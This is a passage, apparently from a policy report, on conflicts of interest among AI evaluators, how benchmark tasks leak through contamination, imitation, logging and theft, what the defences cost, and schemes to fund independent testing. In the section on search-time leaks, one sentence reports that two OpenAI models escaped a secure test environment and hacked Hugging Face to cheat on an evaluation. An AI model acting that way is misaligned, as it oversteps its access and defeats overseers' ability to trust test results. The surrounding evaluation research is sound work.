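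Staff and policy ties also create conflicts of interest. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Leicht writes that the conflict was eventually resolved but arguably reduced political support for the bill. He also notes that many evaluators are funded by donors who also fund policy groups that call for more evaluation, so an evaluator can refuse developers' money and still have a conflict.

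### Credit ratings and audits

Other industries have much longer experience with evaluators paid by those they evaluate. Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, used to charge investors for ratings but began charging the borrowers in the 1970s. Moody's switched a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which created a useful natural experiment.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie's 2012 study, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's was charging borrowers. After S&P started charging them too in 1974, its ratings rose to match. The increase was concentrated among bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most incentive to inflate its ratings. This is stronger evidence than any available about AI evaluators,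 because the study could compare two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after one of them changed who paid.

Competition among evaluators may not reduce the conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. A borrower with more agencies to choose from can more easily drop a strict one. More AI evaluators might likewise make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one, unless someone else chooses the evaluator.

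In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a two-year experiment, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and subjected them to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

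DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found in 2002 that American financial auditors who earned higher fees from a struggling client were no less likely to warn that it might go out of business. They suggested that the auditors' fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation outweighed the fees.

AI evaluations differ from bond ratings in several ways, some of them encouraging. It can take years for a bond to default and prove a rating wrong, but a rival evaluator can test a model within days of its release, as Epoch AI did with o3. Rival evaluators cannot check tests of unreleased models this way.

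A bond issuer always wants a higher rating, but an AI developer wants a high score in mathematics and may want a low one on tests of how much its model helps people make weapons. An evaluator eager to please the developer would therefore inflate some scores and understate others, which makes the bias harder to spot from average scores.

AI evaluators have fewer potential customers than financial auditors, so each one matters more. Auditors also need licences and can be sued by investors, while someone who runs a careless AI evaluation faces few such penalties. With so little to deter them, AI evaluators may not behave as well as the American auditors did.

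### Safeguards and their limits

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard, and the FrontierMath dispute shows that it has to come early and cover access to the benchmark's contents as well as funding. In December 2024, readers could learn that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but they also needed to know that it had the solutions.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form that would state who did an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each heading, and selection and payment had the lowest average, 0.15. Only three reports included any of this information, mostly about people hired for human baselines. The METR, Apollo Research and British government reports in the sample all scored zero, so even evaluators with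 strong claims to independence were leaving it out.

The scores measure what a report mentions, so a low score doesn't mean the tests were flawed. An audit card can't prove that its contents are true, and filling one in takes time that a small evaluator may not have. But a false statement in a signed form is easier to punish than an omission.

Paying evaluators the same amount whatever they find removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results. Apollo Research follows this rule, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants all evaluators to do so. But an evaluator on a fixed fee may still be tempted to please the developer to keep its business, as in the auditors' $120,000 example. A three-year contract that the developer can't cancel over a bad result would weaken that temptation, at least until the last year.

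Editorial independence, which Epoch AI looks for in its partners, means the customer can't change or block the report. This independence is less useful if the developer decides which model the evaluator sees and for how long, because an honest report may then cover the wrong model or rest on too little testing.

Recusal keeps a person with a stake in a developer away from that developer's evaluation. It works well for an employee who owns shares in the developer, but it can't help when the whole evaluator depends on one customer. An evaluator with four engineers may also have nobody else who can do the work.

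The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to turn several of these rules into minimum conditions. According to Dave and colleagues, its 2025 proposal covers access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal. Its 2026 letter also covers ownership and other business ties. Shared conditions are stronger than one evaluator's policy because a developer can't avoid them just by hiring another evaluator in the group. But the developer can still hire an evaluator outside the group or run the test itself, and no law requires it to accept the conditions.

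A benchmark developer that withholds some tasks from the customer, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath Tier 4, can use them to detect whether a model was trained on the rest. This doesn't help detect a biased choice of subjects, because the withheld tasks were commissioned together with the others.

### Do evaluators become part of the publicity?

Leicht's broader complaint applies even to evaluators who follow all these rules. An alarming result gets attention, and it is also evidence to investors and customers that the model is powerful. An outside evaluator's finding that a model can plan and scheme supports the developer's claim to be close to human-level AI. The developer can encourage such findings by deciding which evaluators get access and which results go into the system card. It then releases the model anyway, and the public gets used to warnings that have no consequences.

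Leicht argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often this happens. Developers also have reasons to dislike alarming findings, which can bring regulation or delay a launch. But his account explains how an evaluator could publish a frightening report and stay on good terms with the developer, so a harsh report alone doesn't prove that the evaluator is independent.

The usual reply is that evaluators have little choice. Only the developer has the unreleased model, so even METR, which avoids taking developers' money, needs them to provide access. Few organizations other than the developer have both the money and an immediate reason to pay for testing. If every evaluator refused to work with developers, the public would have only the developers' own reports before each launch.

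That is a good reason to keep testing, but not to accept whatever terms a developer offers. Leicht suggests that evaluations should lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", which might come from a neutral body instead of the evaluator. A developer would find it harder to advertise a report recommending against release, but evaluators who depend on developers for access may be the least willing to write one.

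## How benchmark questions leak and how leaks are prevented

A hard benchmark is most useful while models and their developers haven't seen its tasks. The tasks can leak when people write them, store them or send them to a model.

| Route | Who gains | Who could detect it | Effect on the benchmark's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks end up in training data | Every developer that trains on the web | Developers that search their data, or outsiders who test a model's recall | Buyers pay less for the results |
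| A licensed customer trains on the tasks | That customer | Its own staff, or outsiders with a holdout set | Rivals stop paying for the comparison |
| A developer trains on imitations | The developer and whoever sells the imitations | Hardly anyone | Developers have less need to buy the originals |
| A developer keeps the prompts from a test | The developer of the tested model | Only its own staff | Each test uses up some of the tasks' secrecy |
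| An author resells or reuses a task | The author and the second buyer | The maker, if it ever sees the copy | Exclusive rights are worth less |
| A thief steals tasks from a data company | The thief and any buyers | The company's security staff | Exclusive rights may become worthless |
| A model finds the answers online during a test | The developer of the tested model | Anyone who can read the search logs | Testers must pay for isolation or checking |

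A leaked task can still be useful for training, so a leak does less damage to a company that sells training tasks than to one that sells tests. If the retired auditor sold the 200 ledgers exclusively for up to $2 million and a thief then passed them to a rival developer, the buyer would have something closer to an ordinary licence worth $400,000.

### Public tasks in training data

Developers train models on so much web text that they can include a public benchmark by accident. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* counted 47 benchmarks that leading developers cite and classed 33 as fully open. CodeSOTA sells private evaluations, so it benefits if readers distrust public ones. Its risk ratings are also debatable. It rates the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, as medium, while Epoch AI rates it as high.

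OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details that could only have come from training. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

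OpenAI's other reason was bad grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Many of the faulty tasks had automated checks that rejected working code.

Contamination helps a model more when the grading is flawed. In one task, the checks required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions never mentioned. A good programmer would probably have failed, but GPT-5.2 had memorized that a later version of the software introduced the setting. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score, so the evidence shows exposure more clearly than its effect on scores.

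OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its search had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of broken tasks rather than leakage. By then, scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how much contamination can raise scores by training three copies of a small model. The first copy, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The second, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of those benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. The third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Contamination therefore gave more than half the improvement of the larger clean dataset with about 1% as much data.

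### Licensed customers and imitation

A customer can train on tasks it has bought even if the licence forbids it, though a holdout set may reveal that it did.

Imitation is much harder to catch. A data company could write a ledger with a different firm, currency and duplicated payment. A model that learned to solve it would also have learned to solve the auditors' original, although the two share hardly any text.

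Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such pairs semantic duplicates. They searched for them in the training data of the model Olmo 3, which its developers publish, covering all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger first-stage data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces.

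To test how such duplicates affect scores, they trained Olmo on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and just as much on the other half, which had not been in the training material in any form. In a more realistic experiment, only four training examples in 10,000 were duplicates, and scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points in three model families.

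Training on text that merely resembled MuSR problems barely helped, so general familiarity with the subject doesn't explain the gain. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests the model learned to solve MuSR's particular kind of problem rather than to reason better in general. But Olmo's scores on those puzzles were close to guessing, so a modest improvement might not have shown up. The main experiments also used a small model, and the effect varied between benchmarks, so a frontier model might gain more or less.

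Developers try to remove benchmark tasks from their training data, mostly by searching for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues recreated several published methods and applied them to the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5%, and together they removed about 11% of the duplicates from Codeforces and 0.6% of those from MBPP. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, online discussions and AI-generated examples can still lead a model to the answer after a developer has deleted the original question.

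Suppose a developer learns that the auditors' test is about duplicated payments and orders 3,000 bookkeeping tasks from a data company at $500 each. For $1.5 million, it gets plenty of practice on the kind of problem the test uses. It hasn't copied a ledger or broken a licence, since the auditors don't own the idea of a payment entered twice. The data company may not know which test the developer has in mind.

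The developer may also have a good reason for the order, because trainee accountants practise on ledgers and a bank would like a model that has done the same. The practice is misleading only if the model improves on the auditors' kind of ledger and hardly at all on other bookkeeping.

Withholding some of the auditors' ledgers wouldn't expose imitation, because imitation raises scores on withheld tasks too. Epoch AI compared the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has with those it doesn't. This is a reasonable check for copying, but it provides little evidence about training on similar problems.

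### Prompts in a developer's logs

Private tasks don't stay entirely private when someone tests a model on them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares this with school exams. A student remembers a few questions at most, but a tester using a developer's online service has to send it every task in full, and the developer may keep them.

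This also applies to holdout sets. When Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on the 20 Tier 4 problems it has withheld from OpenAI, the problems normally have to pass through servers that OpenAI controls or rents. Epoch AI doesn't send the solutions, so OpenAI would still have to find the problems in its logs and solve them. There is no evidence that it has done so.

Outsiders can't rule out that a developer has recorded the ledgers, and the risk grows with sales. If the auditors sell test reports to six developers, all six have had a chance to record the ledgers by the end of the first round. Going first is therefore worth paying more for if a customer wants an untouched test.

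### Authors who sell their work twice

An accountant who wrote a ledger for the auditors could change the names and amounts and sell it again to a company that makes training tasks. A contract can give the auditors ownership of the ledger, but the accountant will still remember what made it difficult. Some reuse will be innocent, because people who write many tasks tend to return to tricks that worked.

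There seems to be no public case of an author reselling tasks from a hard benchmark. The closest dispute is over training data from Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor wanted more customers in Asia, including Chinese developers. Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian business news report, that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

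The critics run or founded competing companies, and nobody in the dispute produced evidence about benchmark tasks. A benchmark maker might still reasonably worry, because one data company can use the same experts to serve several rival developers, and those experts take what they have learned from one job to the next.

### The Mercor breach

Data companies also hold valuable material in one place. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models. The harmful versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but many companies download the tool automatically or often. Mercor confirmed that it was among thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

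The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web (2026), citing court filings and the hackers' claims, listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Accounts differ on how much of this Mercor has confirmed. TechRepublic reported that the company had not validated the hackers' figure.

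Unconfirmed reports said that the thieves might also have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI kept its current projects going but investigated whether its training data had been exposed. Mercor makes the APEX benchmarks as well as training data, so the breach is evidence that benchmark tasks could be stolen, although no public report says that any were.

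It also did little damage to Mercor's sales. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Meta had not returned by July, but *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation.

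Perhaps customers cared more about getting experts than about secrecy, or had no better supplier. A company that mainly sells a secret test might not recover as easily as Mercor did. Mercor's experts can quickly write new training tasks, but a benchmark maker has to replace its whole product if the answer key leaks.

### Answers found during the test

A model with web access may look up the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six sets of medical questions to study agents that search the web before answering. On MedMCQA, an old and widely copied set of exam questions, their main agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got more than 95% of those right. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another old set.

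Newer tests were less exposed. The agent found explicit answers to only three of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that CodeSOTA classes as held-out and low-risk. Across all six sets, Wang and colleagues estimated that contamination raised scores by up to 4%. The effect is fairly small because the agent would have answered many of the exposed questions correctly anyway. The estimate assumes that exposed and unexposed questions were equally difficult, which may not be true.

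This is the easiest kind of leak to detect if the tester has the search logs. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the pages their agent had opened. On one set of questions, the model found 83% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. Many commercial systems don't show outsiders enough of their searches to make this check possible.

Cutting off the internet removes the problem in principle, but also makes it impossible to test how well an agent does research online. Isolation can also fail. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

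### Telling memory from skill

The most direct way to measure memorisation is to write new tasks that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. In an early comparison recounted by Truong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved all ten older Codeforces programming problems but none of ten recent ones. The gap is too large to be luck, but the recent problems may also have been harder. In 2024 Scale AI made a more careful comparison with GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on the popular GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading ones did about equally well on both sets.

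Suppose the auditors have published their 200 ledgers and now write 100 new ones, and some equally hard bookkeeping tasks of other kinds. They might get the following scores.

| Model | Published ledgers | Fresh ledgers | Other bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the ledgers came out | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Remembers some published ledgers | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Practised on imitations | 80% | 80% | 65% |
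| Better at bookkeeping in general | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The old model's results in the first row show that the three sets are about equally hard. The 15-point gap in the second row comes from memory. If the model would solve 65% of the ledgers through skill and always gets a remembered one right, it must remember about 43% of the published answers. The auditors can't distinguish the third model from the fourth using the fresh ledgers alone, so they also need the other bookkeeping tasks to detect imitation.

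Small gaps are expensive to measure. With 200 old ledgers and 100 new ones, the margin of error on a 15-point gap is about 11 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 600 ledgers of each kind. At the illustrative budget's $3,000 per task, including review, the 600 new ledgers alone would cost $1.8 million.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is a marker string, a unique line of random characters that a benchmark maker puts in every file. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string, and a model that can has probably seen the files. OpenAI recommends both these markers and passwords on published files, but they help only against accidents. Somebody who pastes a ledger from the benchmark into a forum will probably leave out the marker, and a developer that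 wants to cheat can remove it.

Holdout tasks cost as much to write as any others, and keeping them private means giving up outside review. They work well against customers who train on the tasks they have bought. They work less well against logging, because every test exposes them, and least well against imitation.

Some makers publish the questions and withhold only the solutions. This lets outsiders look for ambiguous wording, but a developer can pay people to work out the answers. At two hours per ledger and $60 an hour, answers for all 200 ledgers would cost $24,000. Solving 48 research mathematics problems, at a week each and $100 an hour, would cost $192,000. A large developer could afford either. The main protection is that the developer would have to cheat deliberately and involve several people, any of whom might talk.

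Replacing tasks regularly limits how long a leak matters. If the maker of a 300-task benchmark replaced a quarter of the tasks every three months, it would spend $225,000 each time, or $900,000 a year, which is as much as the original benchmark cost. The maker also has to keep some old tasks in each round to compare scores over time, and those tasks are the most exposed.

Replacing tasks protects a benchmark less well if the retired tasks are published, as they often are so that others can check them, because developers can train on them to prepare for similar tasks. If the results for MuSR carry over, a developer that trains on last year's ledgers will do better on this year's, even if it has never seen the new ones.

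Single-use tests replace every question after one use. First Proof writes new research problems for each batch, so a developer gains little by logging them. Fifty new ledgers at $3,000 each would cost $150,000, which is a lot for testing one model, but testing five models together would reduce the cost to $30,000 per model.

Under a no-logging agreement, the developer promises not to keep or read the prompts from a test. This costs little extra, but the evaluator can't verify from outside that the developer keeps the promise. The agreement would be stronger in writing, with a right to inspect the developer's systems and a penalty for violations. The developer may also be reluctant to switch off logs that its security staff use to spot misuse.

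Secure computing could replace some of that trust. The developer and the evaluator would first agree on a testing program and run it on a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Each side checks the statement before sending the key to its own encrypted files. The program runs the model on the tasks, grades the answers and releases only the scores, so the developer never sees the tasks and the evaluator never sees the model's inner workings.

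Both sides still have to trust the hardware and the testing program, and the developer may have to adapt a very large model to run on that hardware. Evaluators need to read a model's answers to find broken tasks and cheating, but the more answers the program releases, the more it may reveal about the tasks or the model. The method suits short questions with clear answers better than week-long projects that need the internet.

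NIST, the US standards agency, has long used a simpler arrangement for face recognition. According to Truong and colleagues, it tests companies' software on data that it often keeps secret even after the test. AI developers may be less willing to hand over their most capable models, which they guard closely.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining many of these defences in a system called PeerBench. It would run models on secret tasks in a sealed environment, replace a fixed share of the tasks each round, and publish the retired ones. Before a test, the makers would publish a hash of each task, a short code computed from its file. Changing a single figure in a task would change its hash, so anyone who later saw the task could confirm that the makers had not altered it after learning the results. The hash can't show that the task was good or that nobody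 leaked it. PeerBench has a prototype, but the paper presents it as a proposal and doesn't report a trial of how well it stops leaks.

### Should the tasks be secret?

Wohnig and colleagues also make the case against private benchmarks. The owner alone decides who can take the test, which tasks to change and how to score the answers. Outsiders can't tell whether a model improved or the selection of tasks favoured it, and they can't easily find mistakes. FutureHouse could dispute answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions, but outsiders could not read most of FrontierMath. However, SWE-bench Verified was public, and models memorised parts of it.

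Truong and colleagues suggest keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and exact scoring rules) private and publishing its design (what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so). Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. The auditors could likewise publish their qualifications, the kinds of error they test for, and a study of whether models with high scores make fewer mistakes in real companies' books.

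In some economic theories, people have less reason to game a result when they don't know exactly how they will be judged. Whether this justifies withholding information about a benchmark depends on how developers would use that information. If they used it to make their models better at bookkeeping, openness could be preferable.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* reaches a similar recommendation with an equation for how a benchmark's validity, B, changes from one period to the next:

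B(next) = [1 − δ(c, z)]B + A(H, I, a)

δ (delta) is the share of validity that the benchmark loses. It rises with the ability of the leading models, c, and with exposure, z. A is the validity that new work adds, which depends on access to experts (H), investment (I) and accountability (a). Revealing live tasks raises z and so lowers future validity. Revealing procedures, such as who wrote the tasks and how the makers check for contamination, raises a and so increases it. Independence from the tested companies also raises a.

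For example, suppose B is 100. The benchmark loses 20% of its validity per period if the tasks are secret and 50% if they are public. New work adds 15 if the procedures are secret and 25 if they are public.

| | Procedures secret | Procedures public |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks secret | 95 | 105 |
| Tasks public | 65 | 75 |

The best combination is secret tasks and public procedures, but only because Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect, and they have no data on the sizes. Their equation also ignores that public procedures could make imitation easier. A developer could use a detailed description of the ledger test to order similar practice tasks. If that raised the loss from 20% to 35%, validity would be 90 with public procedures and 95 with secret ones, and the recommendation would reverse.

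The equation also leaves out the benefit of outsiders finding mistakes in public tasks. Benchmark makers can get some of that benefit without publishing anything by having a few independent experts solve a random sample of tasks under a confidentiality agreement. If a third of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a sample of ten will include at least one wrong answer about 98% of the time. At eight hours per task and $100 an hour, checking ten tasks would cost $8,000.

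## Proposals for paying evaluators independently of AI companies

Most proposals for independent evaluation either put an intermediary between the developer and the evaluator or replace the developer's money with public funds or donations. A good scheme has to raise enough money, stop the tested companies from steering the work, attract experts who can write hard tasks, and keep those tasks secret.

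| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who owns the tasks | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers | The fund's administrator | Open question | Developer and overseer in full, public in summary |
| Levy or release fee | Developers, by law | The body that receives the money | Depends on that body | Depends on the law |
| Government-built test | Taxpayers | A public institute, which may do the work itself | The government | Officials, and often the developer |
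| Grant | Donors or taxpayers | The funder | Usually the evaluator | Usually the public |
| Promise to buy | A donor, government or pool | Nobody: any maker can try | The buyer, after payment | Depends on the contract |
| Required audit | The audited developer | Usually the developer | The auditor | The developer, and sometimes a regulator |
| Insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer or its auditor | The insurer and the developer |

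### A pooled fund

In a pooled fund, several developers pay into one account and its administrator hires the evaluators. A 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press would have each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a share that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period.

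That plan relies on developers to volunteer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* instead proposes a law to make them pay. Approved evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a plan that names the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would reject technically weak plans before comparing prices. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a skill, but could not choose the evaluator. The administrator would pay at milestones, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more failures.

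The developer and an oversight body would see the full report, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. An evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

Funding that companies give voluntarily is easy to lose. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that started with $130 million. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still needs Meta to add more. If five developers each gave an evaluation fund $20 million a year and two left after harsh reports, the fund would lose 40% of its income. US law avoids this problem in financial auditing by requiring listed companies to pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors.

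The pollution experiment in Gujarat is the best evidence that pooling makes auditors more honest, though random assignment and spot checks may explain part of its success. But with a pool, developers would need to win over only one administrator instead of a dozen evaluators, and every evaluator would depend on that administrator for work.

One way to limit capture is to restrict what AI companies can fund. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI companies should not fund work that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean, but that they could pay for testing tools that all evaluators share. Hard tasks are difficult to classify under this rule because choosing which laboratory skills to test, for instance, partly decides what counts as a dangerous model.

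A large fund could pay experts well and set money aside for repeat tests. If it owned the tasks and lent them to evaluators, it could stop evaluators from reselling them, but one break-in might expose every test.

### What a small levy would raise

A levy is a compulsory charge, such as a percentage of revenue. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion. If revenue stays at that level for a year, a 0.1% levy would raise about $50 million from OpenAI alone.

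That is a lot compared with what evaluators have now. AVERI, one of the newer organisations, is a non-profit that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits. According to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years.

| Evaluation money | Amount | Months of the levy needed to match it |
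|---|---|---|
| METR's commitments, announced August 2026 | $71 million | 17 |
| Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI | $22.7 million | 5 |
| AVERI's two-year target | $13 million | 3 |
| The American institute's allotment for 2024 | Up to $10 million | 2 |

If the levy's administrator spent 10% on running costs and kept 20% in reserve, $35 million a year would remain. Half would pay for about 19 sets of 300 tasks at the illustrative budget's $900,000 per set, and the other half could pay for running them. Finding people to write and check 5,700 hard tasks a year would probably be more difficult than raising the money.

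The law would have to define revenue carefully. Axios (October 2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that an earlier figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full. At a rate of 0.1%, that accounting choice would change the amount owed by $20 million a year. Google could also dispute how much of its search and cloud income comes from AI.

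A fee for each release avoids that argument. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products. Leading developers each release a model about every two months on average, so five developers would release around 30 models a year, and a fee of $1.67 million per release would raise $50 million. The money would arrive when the testers needed it. But developers could combine releases or call a new model a minor update, and an agency funded by release fees would have a reason to keep releases frequent.

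Neither a levy nor a fee guarantees independence, because legislators still have to decide who spends the money. They could give it to a pooled fund, a public institute or the general budget.

### Matching the test to its maker

The Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, starts from the test instead of the money. It describes four ways to develop an evaluation:

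- A public AI institute writes it. This gives strong secrecy and independence, but it is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow.
- The institute writes it together with contractors. This adds specialist knowledge but takes more coordination.
- Public bodies, foundations or developers fund a third party to write it. This encourages experiments and repeat studies, with less oversight of quality.
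- The developer writes it, voluntarily or because a law requires it. The developer has the skills and the model, but also a conflict of interest.

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among these, although its abstract mentions nine. The table applies them to a classified test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and to a public benchmark of office work that uses the retired auditor's ledgers.

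| Criterion | Classified biological test | Office-work benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Very rare | Common among accountants |
| Sensitive information | Classified | None |
| Urgency | High | Low |
| Makers' incentive to prevent the harm | Weak, since outsiders would suffer most of it | Stronger, since customers can leave |
| Access to the model | Deep | Ordinary |
| Cost | High | Moderate |
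| Skill in testing methods | High | Moderate |
| Ease of checking the finished test | Low for outsiders | High |

Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who can make the test. They then ask which of those candidates would be quick and independent enough, and whether a public body would notice if a less independent candidate did the job badly.

For the biological test, they conclude that a public institute should do the work because few others could legally see the information. The government would own the tasks, and officials could give the developer a summary of the weaknesses without revealing the questions. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, accepts that outside testers may be particularly helpful in classified areas where developers lack data or expertise.

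Secrecy matters less often than this example might suggest. For example, to test whether a model helps a novice use published biology, the memo recommends paying several third parties to investigate, and possibly requiring developers to run tests that others can check.

The memo doesn't discuss office work, but its criteria suggest that a third party should write the ledgers. A developer could write them faster, but it wants to sell its model to the banks. Outside accountants could check a sample, so a funder would not need to supervise every step. Banks might pay for the test themselves, and then public money would be better spent elsewhere.

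Grants suit this kind of work because evaluators can start without waiting for a law, but they give the funder much power over what evaluators test. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the American government and carmakers, limits this power by assigning research and review to separate committees that work independently of its sponsors. An AI fund could do the same, though two committees would be a heavy burden for small evaluators.

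### Government capacity, speed and politics

Few companies build frontier models, so a government could test all of these models without a huge staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five such companies, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Suppose there are 30 releases a year and evaluating each one takes a team of eight people six weeks. Four teams, or 32 people, could do the work. Their salaries would cost $6.4 million at $200,000 each, or $16 million at $500,000 each, which is closer to what some developers pay. Salary caps could prevent a government agency from paying $500,000 salaries, even if it had the money.

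A shortage of staff would weaken even mandatory testing. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan that would require the American institute to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. Developers could go ahead if the institute missed its deadline, so understaffing would lead to models being released before their evaluations were finished.

Contracting out can also be slow. If an agency takes nine months to award a contract and the maker needs six months to write the tasks, the tasks would arrive 15 months after the agency described what it wanted, which is longer than the 14 months models took to saturate FrontierMath Tier 4. An agency could approve several makers in advance and order tasks from them within weeks, but this would favour established firms.

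A contractor's independence can also change. Scale AI announced in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* that the US AI Safety Institute would help create benchmarks and outside organisations would run them. Meta later bought 49% of Scale.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends correcting underinvestment through public institutes with their own programmes for recruiting top experts. Esposito and Zhang would protect these institutes by law from the companies they test. Politicians could still cut an institute's budget or tell it to stop studying an awkward subject. A non-governmental overseer would be safer from political interference and could pay higher salaries, but it would need an income that politicians can't easily withdraw, such as a fixed fee.

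### Promising to buy a good benchmark

A funder could publish a standard and promise to buy any benchmark that meets it. Governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar promise, worth $1.5 billion, to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. No one seems to have made such a promise for AI benchmarks yet.

The standard for a set of 300 office-work tasks might require that no leading model score above 30% and that independent accountants find almost no errors in a random sample. The funder pays only if the set meets the standard, so the price must compensate the maker for the risk of failure. If the set costs $900,000 to make and has a 50% chance of meeting the standard, the price must be at least $1.8 million for the maker to break even on average. With a 25% chance, it must be at least $3.6 million.

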